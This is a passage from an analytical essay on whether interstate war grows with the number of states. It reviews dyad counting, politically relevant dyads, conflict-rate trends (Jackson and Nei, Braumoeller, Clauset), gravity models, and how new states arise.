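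The same thing happens with any fixed distance on a planet of fixed size. Pickering describes an earlier dataset that left out very small states and pairs of states more than 950 kilometres apart, and so covered only 7% of possible pairs. Even so, the number of pairs within a given distance can grow quickly. If states became smaller and more numerous everywhere, the share of pairs within that distance would eventually level off, and their number would then grow with the square of the number of states.

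The exponent for pairs within reach therefore depends on why nearby states fight. If they fight because they share a border, the number of dangerous pairs grows in proportion to the number of states. If they fight because their forces can cover a certain distance, the number of dangerous pairs can grow in proportion to the total number of pairs, as in the counting argument.

### When the risk depends on the number of states

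Studies like Bremer's assume that pairs of states with the same characteristics have the same chance of war in 1830 as in 1960. *The Hazard of War* (Raknerud and Hegre 1997) shows that the growing number of countries violates this assumption. The paper is about whether democracies fight each other, but the same problem affects the counting argument.

A simple case shows why the assumption fails. Suppose that each state takes part in k wars a year on average, all of them between two states, and that k does not depend on how many other states exist. The total is then Nk/2 wars a year. Dividing by the N(N − 1)/2 pairs gives the average chance for each:

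chance of war per pair = k / (N − 1)

As the number of states rises from 47 to 187, the divisor rises from 46 to 186 and the average chance that a pair will fight falls to about a quarter of its earlier value. It falls because many of the new pairs are unlikely to fight, not because any pair has become friendlier.

This can bias the results of a study that covers a long period. Most of the observations come from the later years, when there were more pairs and the average pair was less likely to fight. Any characteristic that became more common over the same period could appear to prevent war, even if it had no effect.

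Raknerud and Hegre argue that researchers cannot adequately solve this within the usual framework of one observation per pair per year. They instead follow each pair through continuous time with a Cox regression, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. In its general form, the chance that a pair goes to war at time t, if it is still at peace, is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

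The first part, h₀(t), is a baseline that all pairs share at time t. The second part raises or lowers the risk according to the pair's characteristics, such as contiguity or an alliance. When a war starts, the method compares the pair that fought with the other pairs that could have fought at the same time. If t is the calendar date, anything that affects every pair equally on that date cancels out.

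An increase in the number of states does not affect every pair equally. France and Germany have the same border and the same quarrels whether there are 47 states in the world or 187, so there is little reason for their risk of war to fall with the average. Raknerud and Hegre therefore add "relevance" to their model to capture how a pair's probability of war depends on the size of the international system. The model also takes into account whether the states are neighbours, major powers or allies, how stable they are, and whether earlier or nearby wars affect them.

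If the chance of war per pair depends on the number of states, then multiplying the current rate per pair by a future number of pairs gives the wrong number of wars.

### Can researchers ignore the other pairs?

A more common solution is to drop most pairs before the analysis and keep only the politically relevant ones (neighbours and pairs that include a major power). Bremer used all pairs, but this filter has become routine. The software package peacesciencer, made for conflict research, includes an updated example of his analysis in which a single line of code removes the pairs that are not politically relevant.

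The filter removes about nine-tenths of the pairs. Suppose that 7 of 187 states are major powers. Each can be paired with 180 other states, and the seven form 21 pairs among themselves:

7 × 180 + 21 = 1,281

Adding all 555 possible land borders, and ignoring any overlap, gives 1,836 relevant pairs, or 10.6% of the total. Including neighbours across water would raise this figure somewhat.

Those pairs account for most conflicts. Bennett's *Exploring Operationalizations of Political Relevance* (2006) estimates that the filter misses 15% to 20% of them. If about a tenth of pairs produce 80% to 85% of conflicts, a relevant pair is roughly 35 to 50 times as likely as any other to be in one. The filter also works better for wars than for lesser disputes, and better for the states that start a conflict than for those that join later. A small country that joins a distant ally's war, for example,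 may have no border with its opponent.

Bennett tried to revise the definition to include every conflict. His version included more of them, but he concluded that it would be difficult to reach 100%. Some pairs of small, distant states do clash, and any simple rule that identifies them in advance also readmits many pairs that never will.

*The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads* (Lemke and Reed 2001) examines two ways the filter could distort results. It could misclassify pairs, for example by treating a major power and a remote island state as likely opponents. It could also introduce selection bias, because relevant pairs are not a random sample of all pairs. Lemke and Reed found evidence of both problems, but neither substantively changed estimates of what causes conflict. They concluded that the filter is not especially objectionable on these grounds, though they thought retrospective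 sampling, which compares the conflicts that occurred with a sample of peaceful cases, might be more useful.

This is reassuring for someone studying whether alliances prevent war, but less so for someone estimating how many wars to expect. The filter misses conflicts between the pairs it excludes, and the number of those pairs grows with the square of the number of states. A researcher who ignores these conflicts could describe the past fairly well and still underestimate conflict in a world with many more states.

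The filter also assumes that there are few major powers. If M of N states can fight at any distance, the number of pairs that include at least one of them is

M(N − M) + M(M − 1)/2

When M stays at 7, each additional ordinary state adds only seven of these pairs. If 40 of the 187 states had such forces, the number would rise from 1,281 to 6,660, or 38% of all pairs. If every state had them, M would equal N and the formula would give N(N − 1)/2, the total number of pairs. The counting argument is most plausible in that case, where every state can reach every other.

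### Opportunity or territory?

States that can reach each other still need a reason to fight. Neighbours may fight more often because they have more opportunity, or because they have more to fight about. Bremer illustrated the first explanation with boxers, who cannot fight unless they can reach each other. Vasquez favours the second, and suggests that human territoriality leads neighbouring states to use force to mark out their land.

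There is good evidence that territory makes disputes more dangerous. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, compared disputes over territory with disputes over a state's policies or its form of government, and generally found that territorial disputes increase the probability of war. According to Hensel's figures, which Reed and Chiba cite, just over a quarter of militarized disputes involve explicit territorial claims, but more than half of full-scale wars do. That makes a territorial dispute about three times as likely as another dispute to become a war. Opportunity may still matter, since a state may press a claim only where it could send troops.

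Reed and Chiba tried to separate the explanations with a method that economists developed to study pay gaps between men and women. They estimated how characteristics such as alliances, trade, democracy and relative power affect conflict, separately for neighbours and for other pairs. If pairs had the characteristics of neighbours but responded to them as distant pairs do, they would have about a 1.4% chance of a dispute each year, compared with 0.16% for actual distant pairs and 6.3% for actual neighbours.

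Differences in characteristics explain only about 20% of the gap between neighbours and distant pairs. The largest contributions come from the distance between capitals, at 10.5%, and the presence of a major power, at 7.4%. The more even balance of power between neighbours contributes 1.1%. Neighbours are also more democratic on average, which narrows the gap by about 5%.

The other 80% comes from differences in how neighbours and distant pairs respond to the same conditions. For example, neighbours that are allied or trade closely have fewer disputes than other neighbours, while distant allies have more disputes than distant states without an alliance. Reed and Chiba call this part of the gap "behavior" and see it as support for the territorial explanation.

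The method does not support so strong a conclusion. The model has no measure of territorial claims, so the 80% includes the effect of everything left out, such as old grievances or divided ethnic groups. It could also reflect opportunity, because a state that would take advantage of a shift in power next door may ignore the same shift on a continent its army could not reach.

Great powers are another useful case because many of them can fight far from home. *War and rivalry among great powers* (2001) jointly estimates which great powers become rivals and which rivals go to war. After accounting for the effect of contiguity on whether great powers become rivals, it finds that contiguity reduces the probability of war between those that do.

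If opportunity is the main limit, many distant pairs that are now harmless could become dangerous when states acquire longer-range weapons. If most wars also need a territorial quarrel, longer reach would add much less risk, because distant states rarely claim the same land. Britain and Argentina were an exception in 1982. Both claimed the Falklands, and Britain had a navy that could reach them. Pickering notes that the fighting caused only about 910 to 950 battle deaths, so a strict reading of the 1,000-death rule would exclude it from the list of wars.

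## Is war between the pairs that could fight becoming rarer?

The number of wars per possible pair of states has fallen about tenfold since the middle of the twentieth century, though the number of wars has hardly changed. Much of the fall comes from growth in the number of pairs rather than from pairs becoming more peaceful. Researchers who calculate the rate using only the pairs that could realistically fight, or who count lesser disputes along with wars, reach different answers.

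### The rate per pair

From 1820 to 1959, the average pair of states fought 0.00056 wars a year, or about one every 1,800 years. From 1960 to 2000, the figure was 0.00005, or one every 20,000 years. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) calculates these rates from the Correlates of War dispute data. Splitting the period at 1950 or 1970 instead gives about the same fall.

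Jackson and Nei also report wars per country, which fell from 0.012 to 0.004 a year. Comparing the two rates reveals how many wars lie behind them. There are (N − 1)/2 pairs for every state, so

wars per state / wars per pair = (N − 1)/2

This gives an average of about 44 states in the earlier period and 161 in the later one. Multiplying each by its rate per state gives roughly 0.53 and 0.64 wars a year.

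| Yearly rate | 1820–1959 | 1960–2000 | Change | Exponent that would keep it constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 0.53 | 0.64 | up by about a fifth | 0 |
| Wars per state | 0.012 | 0.004 | down to a third | 1 |
| Wars per bordering pair | 0.0042 | 0.0013 | down to about a third | 1 |
| Wars per possible pair | 0.00056 | 0.00005 | down to about an eleventh | 2 |

The row for bordering pairs uses the largest number of land borders that a map can have, 3N − 6, and treats every war as one between neighbours. The second assumption is a simplification, but Jackson and Nei cite an estimate that 86% of significant international wars between 1945 and 1987 were between neighbouring states.

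The scaling exponent for wars is about 0.15. Because the published rates are rounded, it could be between −0.2 and 0.4, still well below the 1 we would expect if wars grew in proportion to the number of states. The rate of disputes per possible pair only halved, from 0.006 to 0.003 a year, which implies an exponent of about 1.5, in line with Harrison and Wolf's results.

A caption in the paper describes the war data as entries for participants, which would give large coalitions extra weight. But the rates look more like counts of wars. Jackson and Nei mention 27 disputes since 1950 that reached the level of war, which is also about one every two years. Counting participants would at least double that rate.

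### How harmless pairs lower the average

Many of the new pairs had little chance of fighting, so the average rate of war per pair could fall without any pair becoming more peaceful. Jackson and Nei count 192 states in 2003. If only the 23 states of 1816 had ever fought, and had kept starting wars at the same rate, the average would have fallen by 2003 to about a seventieth of its 1816 level.

This effect explains only part of the actual fall. Between the two periods in the table, the number of possible pairs per border rose from about 7.5 to 27. That would lower the rate of war per possible pair by a factor of 3.6 even if each border stayed as dangerous as before. The remaining factor of 3.1 comes from a fall in wars per border. Either old neighbours became more peaceful, or the new borders were safer than the old ones from the start.

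### Alliances and trade

Jackson and Nei think that alliances and trade made the difference. In their model, a country is vulnerable if an aggressor and its allies can defeat the country and those of its own allies that have not joined the attack:

M(C) > γ × M(C′)

M stands for military strength, C for the attackers and C′ for the defenders. Defence has the advantage when γ is above 1, and attack has it when γ is below 1.

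A network of alliances is stable if no country is vulnerable, if no new alliance would make one vulnerable, and if both members of every existing alliance would become vulnerable without it. Jackson and Nei show that no network can meet all three conditions when alliances serve only military purposes. Alliances take resources to maintain, so countries drop the ones they do not need. The network that remains is so sparse that other countries can form a new coalition and attack.

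Trade gives countries a reason to keep alliances they would otherwise have dropped, and these extra allies deter attackers. A country also loses trade if it attacks a trading partner.

The history of alliances fits the model. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950, and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. An alliance had about a 70% chance of lasting another five years in the earlier period, and a 95% chance in the later one.

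The timing of trade growth fits less well. World exports were 11.9% of output in 1913, just before the First World War, and 7.1% in 1950. They did not return to the 1913 level until around 1973, so growing trade cannot explain much of any decline in war before then. Jackson and Nei acknowledge that incomes, technology and the number of democracies changed over the same years, and that their figures do not establish causation.

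They also compared pairs of countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other from 1950 to 2000, and found that pairs that traded more were less likely to be at war. War disrupts trade, so the better test is whether trade predicts new wars. The estimate for new wars is significant at conventional levels if the analysis treats each year's observation of the same pair as independent, but not once they allow for the repeated observations. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* also reports null findings after substituting interstate wars for militarized disputes in another researcher's model.

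The table also implies that alliances and trade need to account only for the roughly threefold fall in wars per state or per border, not for a tenfold fall in the danger of war.

### Conflict per opportunity

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought that dividing by every possible pair of states was misleading, since a small, weak country in South America is unlikely to attack one in Africa. His conference paper *Is War Disappearing?* (2013) responded to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that war has been declining for centuries.

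Braumoeller counted uses of force, from missile strikes and border skirmishes up to war, because a government that uses force cannot know how far the fighting will go. According to *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013), a summary from the Mershon Center, a research centre at his university, the number of uses of force held roughly steady until the First World War and then increased. When he divided that number by the number of politically relevant pairs, he found essentially no trend over 200 years.

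He used two definitions of relevance, which he describes in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*. The strict one includes only states that border each other or are separated by at most 150 miles of sea. The other is a sliding scale based on the distance between the states and the capabilities of the stronger one.

Braumoeller concluded that states had become no less willing to fight each other but less able to, because the break-up of empires had left smaller, weaker countries that were farther apart. The difference between willingness and ability matters for his disagreement with Pinker, who claims that people have become more peaceful. It matters less for the counting argument, because a pair of states adds no wars to the count whether it is unwilling or unable to fight.

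Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) refined both parts of the calculation, as he explained in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Pinker had objected that some uses of force, such as an American warship firing missiles at a country that cannot respond, have no chance of becoming wars. Braumoeller accepted the point and counted only uses of force that the other side reciprocated.

He measured the number of opportunities with a scale that he and a co-author had estimated from past conflicts. Each pair counts as a fraction between 0 and 1, according to how easily the two states could reach each other. He says the scale captures clashes between distant states better than the usual filter does. But if distant states rarely fight because they have nothing to fight about, a scale fitted to past conflicts may record their lack of motive as a lack of opportunity.

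Braumoeller then searched for years in which the rate changed. For each year, a program compared the average rate before and after it, then shuffled the data thousands of times to measure how often chance alone produced a difference as large. The procedure adjusted for testing many years, which would otherwise have produced some false alarms.

The clearest change in the rate was a drop of more than half at the end of the Cold War. Depending on the method, the program also detected a rise around the 1850s or 1860s and a fall around the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), a blog post about the book, adds that the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, apart from the jumps during the world wars. A fourfold rise followed by a fall of somewhat more than half would leave the rate a little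 below twice its 1815 level.

This result differs from the flat trend reported in 2013, although both contradict a long decline. It also has the same problem of minor disputes missing from the early records. Braumoeller accepts that the Correlates of War list omits non-European states, but points out that including them would add both conflicts and opportunities for conflict, so the rate could rise or fall.

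Williams, in the textbook chapter *Is War Disappearing?*, recalculates the rate up to 2014 with newer data on confrontations. The chapter counts each pair of states in both directions, so its rates are doubled here to match the others. A relevant pair had about a 0.9% chance per year of a new confrontation from 1820 to 1849 and 1.4% from 1850 to 1879. Since then the rate has tended to return to just under 1.5%, with peaks in the world wars and a somewhat higher level during the Cold War.

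Relevant pairs multiplied more slowly than possible pairs. Halving the chapter's counts gives 253 possible pairs in 1816, of which 124 were relevant and 60 were neighbours, including those across water. With 187 states and seven major powers, there would be roughly 1,800 relevant pairs among 17,391 possible pairs. Relevant pairs would then have increased about 15-fold and possible pairs 69-fold. If conflict per relevant pair had stayed constant, total conflict would have grown as the number of states to the power of about 1.3, which is close to the exponent recorded for disputes.

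Braumoeller's results are therefore easier to reconcile with Jackson and Nei's than they first appear. The number of disputes grew about as fast as the number of relevant pairs and more slowly than the number of possible pairs, while the number of wars grew more slowly than the number of either kind of pair.

Braumoeller also found no downward trend in wars, but he put less faith in that result because wars are so few. If the number of wars stayed flat while relevant pairs multiplied, the rate of war per relevant pair must have fallen, and a test on fewer than 100 wars could easily have missed that fall. When he added wars against colonies and other non-state groups to those between states, the total showed no change over two centuries. He could not turn that total into a rate because nobody knows how many non-state groups could have fought.

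### How regular are wars?

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset objects to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs. He argues that this makes a steady number of wars look like a decline, and that it assumes, with little evidence, that each pair produces wars independently and with equal probability.

Clauset tested Richardson's older idea that wars break out at random at a constant average rate. The Correlates of War list has 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, or one every 1.91 years. Clauset could not distinguish the gaps between them from those that a constant rate would produce. He calls it a mystery that the worldwide rate seemed constant while the number of states rose more than eightfold, and he has no explanation for it. One possibility he raises is that regional changes happened to offset each other, since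 wars became rarer in Europe after 1945 and more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

The sizes of wars are far less regular. Clauset finds that, for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a war with x deaths is roughly proportional to x^(−1.53), a pattern known as a power law. About three in ten wars that kill 10,000 soldiers therefore go on to kill 100,000, and about three in ten of those reach a million. Clauset writes that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

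This makes it hard to tell whether the risk of large wars has changed. Clauset defines a large war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There was one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

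That figure is for a quiet stretch falling anywhere in the record. For a single 64-year period chosen in advance, a constant rate would produce five or fewer large wars about 15% of the time, which is less common but still unremarkable.

Clauset estimates that the pattern since 1940 would have to continue for about another 100 years after 2003 before it counted as a statistically significant change. With no large wars at all, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Braumoeller reached a similar answer for the very largest wars, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. If one breaks out in about 2% of years, 70 years without one has a probability of

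0.98^70 ≈ 24%

and it takes about 150 years for this to fall below 5%.

Pinker calculated much smaller probabilities from the same historical source, including a one-in-a-thousand chance of 65 years with only one war between great powers. Braumoeller attributes the difference to his 2% covering only wars that drew in most of the great powers, which are much rarer than great-power wars in general.

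Failing to find a change does not rule one out. Large wars became half as frequent after 1940, but there are so few of them that a real halving of the risk would be hard to tell from luck. Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. The statistical methods are also in dispute. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that the statistician Nils Hjort thought Braumoeller and Clauset were using the wrong tests, and that other researchers had found a slight decline in the deadliness of wars after the Korean War.

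Because of the power law, the number of wars is a poor guide to total deaths. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance that at least one war in the next 100 years will kill as many soldiers as the Second World War did. Braumoeller puts the chance of an even larger war, with battle deaths above 1% of the world's population, at about 13% over a century with 50 wars, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). Both estimates assume that wars continue to break out at about the historical rate.

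### The years after 2003

That rate may have fallen since the end of Clauset's data. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a review of Braumoeller's book, Reiter (2020) observed that there had been no interstate war since 2003, except arguably the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Wars within states continued.

Two months after the review appeared, Azerbaijan and Armenian forces fought a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh that killed several thousand soldiers, passing the threshold of 1,000 deaths. It counts as an interstate war if coders treat Armenia itself as Azerbaijan's opponent, but not if they treat the unrecognised republic in the disputed territory as the opponent. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 clearly began an interstate war, since both are recognised states and deaths passed the threshold within weeks.

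At one war every 1.91 years, we would expect about ten to begin between 2004 and 2022. Only three did, counting the fighting in Ukraine from 2014, the Nagorno-Karabakh war and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine separately. If the rate had stayed constant, three or fewer wars would begin in such a period about 1% of the time. This is better evidence of a slowdown than anything in the data up to 2003.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the period stands out only in hindsight. Clauset's list also has an 18-year gap between new wars, from 1828 to 1846, though partly because it leaves out some states. Chile's war against the Peruvian-Bolivian Confederation took place during that gap.

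The choice of list also matters for recent decades. Reiter and two colleagues compiled their own list of conflicts between states with at least 500 battle deaths. It includes several after 1945 that the Correlates of War Project had missed, including wars between China and Taiwan in the 1950s, France and Tunisia in 1961, and Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s. Some may appear only because the new list has a lower threshold. Adding the others would raise the exponent for wars somewhat, unless the earlier record is missing a similar share of wars.

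### Time or the number of states?

A flat number of wars does not refute the counting argument by itself. More pairs could have pushed the number up while something else, such as nuclear weapons or trade, pushed it down. Suppose that the number of wars depends on both the number of states and the passage of time:

wars = c × N^b × e^(gt)

Here c is a constant, b is the scaling exponent and g is the yearly change in the risk of war from all other causes. If the number of states also grows at a steady rate n, the number of wars grows at rate bn + g. We can estimate only this sum from the record, and many combinations of b and g produce the same sum.

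Between the midpoints of the two periods in the table, the number of states grew by about 1.4% a year and the number of wars by about 0.2%. If wars would otherwise have grown in proportion to the number of pairs (b = 2), other causes must have reduced the risk by about 2.6% a year, enough to halve it every 26 years. If wars would otherwise have grown in proportion to the number of states (b = 1), other causes reduced the risk by about 1.2% a year. If the number of states had no effect, other causes hardly changed the risk. All three assumptions fit the totals equally well.

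The best evidence on whether growth in the number of states explains a fall in the rate of war comes from periods when the two did not change together. The number of states has barely changed since 2003, so if wars have become rarer since then, something else must be the cause. Even if the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia at the end of the Cold War had increased the number of states by a fifth, the number of borders would have grown by about the same proportion. With the same amount of conflict, the rate per border would then have fallen by only about 17%, far less than the fall of more than half that Braumoeller found.

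Researchers can also follow only the pairs that existed throughout the record, such as Spain and Portugal. New pairs that rarely fight then can't lower the average, so a falling rate would mean that the old pairs had become less likely to fight. It would not show whether the new states contributed to the decline, because the number of states in a given year is the same for every pair.

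## Does it matter how large the added states are and how they arose?

Small states tend to get into fewer wars than large ones, so breaking up a large state should add fewer wars than one would expect from the number of new pairs. New states also face a higher risk of war around independence, when their most likely opponents are often the states that broke away alongside them.

Most of the states added since 1870 had belonged to empires or federations. *From Empire to Nation-State* (Wimmer and Min, 2006) describes six waves of new nation-states. The first followed the collapse of the Spanish empire, and later ones the end of the Ottoman, Habsburg, British, French, Portuguese and Soviet empires. As the number of states rose, their average size fell. *The Incredible Shrinking State* (Lake and O'Mahony, 2004) finds that the average state nearly doubled in size between 1816 and 1876, then shrank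 over the twentieth century. *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* (Müller-Crepon, Girardin and Cederman, 2023) finds that nationalism divided states more than it united them.

### A gravity model of conflict

Larger and more powerful countries are better able to fight and have more reason to, according to Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*. He applies the "gravity model" of the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, which resembles Newton's law of gravity. Economists use the same idea for trade, which they expect to grow with the product of two countries' sizes and to shrink with the distance between them. A simple version for conflict is

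chance of conflict = c × (S₁ × S₂)^a / D^k

Here S₁ and S₂ are the sizes of the two countries, D is the distance between them, and c is a constant. The exponents a and k set how strongly size and distance matter.

Hegre argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor identified in statistical studies of pairs of states, which would include democracy, trade and alliances. He also argues that most studies fail to account properly for size, and that including it improves their estimates for the other factors.

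The counting argument depends on how steeply a country's risk of war rises with its size. Strong evidence that larger countries fight more often doesn't show that the rise is steep, because researchers could be very confident of the relationship even if doubling a country's size raised its risk only slightly.

Hegre also finds that the risk of conflict rises when a country becomes more powerful, even though unequal pairs seem to fight less than evenly matched ones. If losing power likewise lowers the risk, breaking up a great power reduces the risk in each of its pairs but increases the number of pairs.

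### Dividing a fixed total

A hypothetical calculation shows how these two effects combine. Suppose that all states together have a total size of 1, divided equally among N states, and ignore distance for now. Each state has size 1/N, so the product of any two sizes is 1/N² and the chance of war for each pair is c/N^(2a). Multiplying by the number of pairs gives

expected wars = (c/2) × (N − 1) × N^(1 − 2a)

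For large N, this grows roughly as N to the power 2 − 2a. The table shows what happens when the number of states rises from 47 to 187.

| Value of a | Chance of war per pair if both states were half as large | Scaling exponent | Wars multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | about a third lower | 1.4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | half | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | a quarter | about 0 | 1.02 |

The simplest counting argument assumes that a is 0. Hegre found that larger countries fight more, so a is above 0 and the exponent is below 2.

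Wimmer and Min's data give a rough estimate of a. They divided the world into territories with the borders of 2001 and recorded the wars fought in each since 1816. In their two models that include population, the coefficients on its logarithm for interstate war are 0.29 and 0.32, so doubling a territory's population raises the odds that an interstate war starts there by about 22% to 25%. In the hypothetical calculation, doubling one state's size multiplies its risk of war with each other state by 2^a, so these coefficients can be used as estimates of a. The exponent is then about 1.4, with a range of about 1.1 to 1.7 based on the standard errors.

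This is only an approximation, because Wimmer and Min assign each war to the place where its major battles happened. For example, they count the Russo-Japanese War under China. A populous territory may also attract wars between other states.

An exponent of 1.4 roughly fits the rise in disputes, but not the flat number of wars. For size alone to explain the latter, *a* would have to be above 0.9, meaning that doubling a state's size would nearly double its risk. So the fact that states got smaller can explain why conflict grew more slowly than the number of pairs, but probably not why the number of wars stayed so level.

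The value of a also determines who bears the added risk. Suppose a state splits into equal halves. If a is 1, each half has half the old risk of war with any third country, so the third country faces no more risk than before. The only added risk is that the halves will fight each other. If a is 0.5, each half keeps 71% of the old risk, so the third country's total risk rises by 41%.

The assumption of a fixed total is harder to defend. The world's population more than quadrupled between 1870 and 2001, about as much as the number of states did. If we count colonies as part of the states that ruled them, the average state's land and share of the world's population shrank, but its population did not. The calculation still holds if a state's risk depends on its share of the world total, and the Composite Index of National Capabilities measures power by such shares. If risk depends on absolute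 population instead, the average state was no smaller, and the exponent goes back to about 2.

Distance also complicates the calculation. If every state is divided into four, the distance between neighbouring capitals falls by half. If a is 0.5, the smaller sizes alone cut the risk between two neighbours to a quarter of its old level. But if the risk is also inversely proportional to distance, the shorter distance doubles that figure, so the risk falls only to half its old level.

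### Why peace can lead to more countries

In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore reverse the usual order of cause and effect by arguing that a lower risk of conflict causes countries to break up, which can then produce more conflict.

Their model places the world's population evenly along a line. Each country needs a government, which costs K regardless of the country's size. Large countries spread this cost over more people, but people at the edges live far from the government and have different preferences from it. The parameter g measures how much they dislike this distance.

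People then meet in random pairs to divide some resources. Two people from the same country always share equally, and each gets e. Two people from different countries come into conflict with probability p, in which case each one's share depends on how much their country spends on defence.

A large country has two advantages when conflict is likely: its citizens meet fewer foreigners, and they divide the cost of defence among more people. As p falls, these advantages shrink and people prefer smaller countries. If voters can redraw borders by majority, the number of countries is approximately

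N = √((g − pe) / 2K)

A random meeting is between foreigners with probability 1 − 1/N, so the share of meetings that end in conflict is

M = p × (1 − 1/N)

This has the same form as the hypothetical calculation with a = 1, except that p and N now change together. The next table uses invented values (g = 1, e = 1 and K = 0.0125).

| Chance of conflict between foreigners (p) | Countries | Meetings that end in conflict | Defence spending per person |
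|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 45% | 0.225 |
| 0.775 | 3 | 52% | 0.258 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 45% | 0.225 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8% | 0.042 |

When p falls from 0.9 to 0.775, a third country forms and conflict becomes more common. Even at 0.6, the world has as much conflict as at 0.9. Defence spending changes in the same way, which is how Alesina and Spolaore explain the disappointing "peace dividend" after the Cold War. Only a much larger fall in p makes this world clearly more peaceful.

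The increase depends on starting with a few large countries. In a world of 47 equal countries, 98% of random meetings are already between foreigners, so further division could raise conflict by only about 2%. The model is more useful for a region that starts as a single state. If that state breaks into six equal countries, the share of meetings between foreigners rises from zero to five-sixths.

Alesina and Spolaore acknowledge that their model leaves out alliances, concentrates on countries of equal size, and gives every pair of foreigners the same chance of conflict however far apart they live. They also count military threats and hard bargaining over trade as "conflict", so M is not a count of wars. The published version, *Conflict, defense spending, and the number of nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2006), covers dictatorships as well as democracies. In *War, peace, and the size of countries*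 (2005), Alesina and Spolaore use a separate model that allows for peaceful bargaining, and find that clearer international property rights could also lead to the break-up of countries and more local conflicts.

### Are larger territories worth fighting over?

Lake and O'Mahony (2006), in *Territory and war*, predict the opposite. They argue that larger national territories are more valuable, so conflict over territory should have increased as states grew in the nineteenth century and decreased as they shrank in the twentieth. They report relatively strong support for this, worldwide and within regions, from the pattern of interstate wars and the issues behind them.

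The timing roughly matches the rise and fall in wars that Gleditsch and Pickering found. A match at the world level is weak evidence, though, because many things rose and then fell over those two centuries. The regional results help because they allow comparison between the histories of different regions.

Other causes could explain both trends. In their earlier article, Lake and O'Mahony partly attribute the shrinking of states to open trade, which allowed small democracies to prosper. Trade and democracy may have made war less likely too, whatever the size of the states.

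The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the estimates of a. Dividing a fixed amount of land among more states reduces the number of wars only if a is greater than 1, and Wimmer and Min's coefficients are about one third. However, their coefficients measure the effect of a territory's own population, whereas Lake and O'Mahony's theory concerns the average area of all states.

### War around the birth of a state

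New states may raise the risk of war because they are new, whatever their size. Wimmer and Min looked for this effect by aligning the histories of 150 territories by the year each became a nation-state. They date this to the first constitution that made a nation of equal citizens the source of political authority. More than twice as many territories were at war in the years around that date as several decades before or after it.

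Wars of secession peaked just before a nation-state formed. Interstate wars rose sharply around the same time and then declined steadily over the following century.

Wimmer and Min's explanation centres on ethnic politics. Empires ruled many peoples without claiming to represent any one of them, but a nation-state governs in the name of a particular people. Its leaders tend to favour that group over minorities. If a neighbouring state mistreats members of the same group, the leaders may try to annex the land where those members live.

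The evidence is weaker for interstate wars than for civil wars. The rise and fall in interstate wars is statistically significant across all territories, but not among the 76 with full data for the years around the change. Wimmer and Min also date the change to when a territory became a nation-state, which is not always when it became independent. Japan and Switzerland, for example, became nation-states without forming a new country.

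If the pattern is right, it contradicts part of the counting argument, which implies that a new state adds the same risk every year it exists because its pairs with other states remain. Wimmer and Min's results suggest that the added risk starts high and fades over several decades. A count made soon after a wave of independence would then exaggerate the lasting effect of having more states.

New states also tend to appear in geographic clusters, as Gibler points out in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*. The break-up of the Soviet Union, for example, replaced one state with fifteen. In a world of 187 states, the fourteen additional ones form 2,408 pairs with countries outside the former union, while the fifteen successors form only 105 pairs among themselves. Yet all three interstate wars that began between 2004 and 2022 were within those 105 pairs. Two were between Russia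 and Ukraine, and one was between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

Combining states can be violent too. Wimmer and Min find that war was about twice as common when an empire absorbed a territory as in the decades that followed.

### When a civil war becomes an interstate war

Some wars involving new states continue conflicts that began inside an old one. Eritrean rebels fought the Ethiopian government for about thirty years, until 1991, in what researchers class as a civil war. Eritrea became independent in 1993. The two countries fought over their border from 1998 to 2000, and the same researchers classed that war as interstate because Eritrea was by then a state.

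Alesina and Spolaore's model assumes that people in the same country never fight, so any conflict between the fragments of a broken-up country appears in it as additional conflict. But if those people would have fought anyway, the break-up has only changed the classification of some violence from civil war to interstate war.

The Correlates of War Project classifies wars by the status of the participants, so its count of interstate wars can rise when rebels or colonies become states. This raises the scaling exponent without an increase in fighting. Wimmer and Min instead classify wars by what the participants wanted, such as independence or the conquest of another state.

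Two other effects lower the exponent. If Alesina and Spolaore are right, the number of states grows after the danger of conflict has fallen. Wars can also destroy empires, as the First World War did, and leave more states in the peace that follows. In both cases, a larger number of states coincides with a quieter period, even if the additional states make war more likely. Borders usually change without war, though. Wimmer and Min cite a study that found violence in only about a quarter of territorial changes between 1816 and 1980.

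Reclassification could noticeably change the count of interstate wars. Wimmer and Min's list contains 111 interstate wars and 109 wars of secession. If a tenth of the wars of secession had started just after independence instead of before it, the list would contain about 10% more interstate wars, with no additional fighting.

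## Are evenly matched states more likely to fight?

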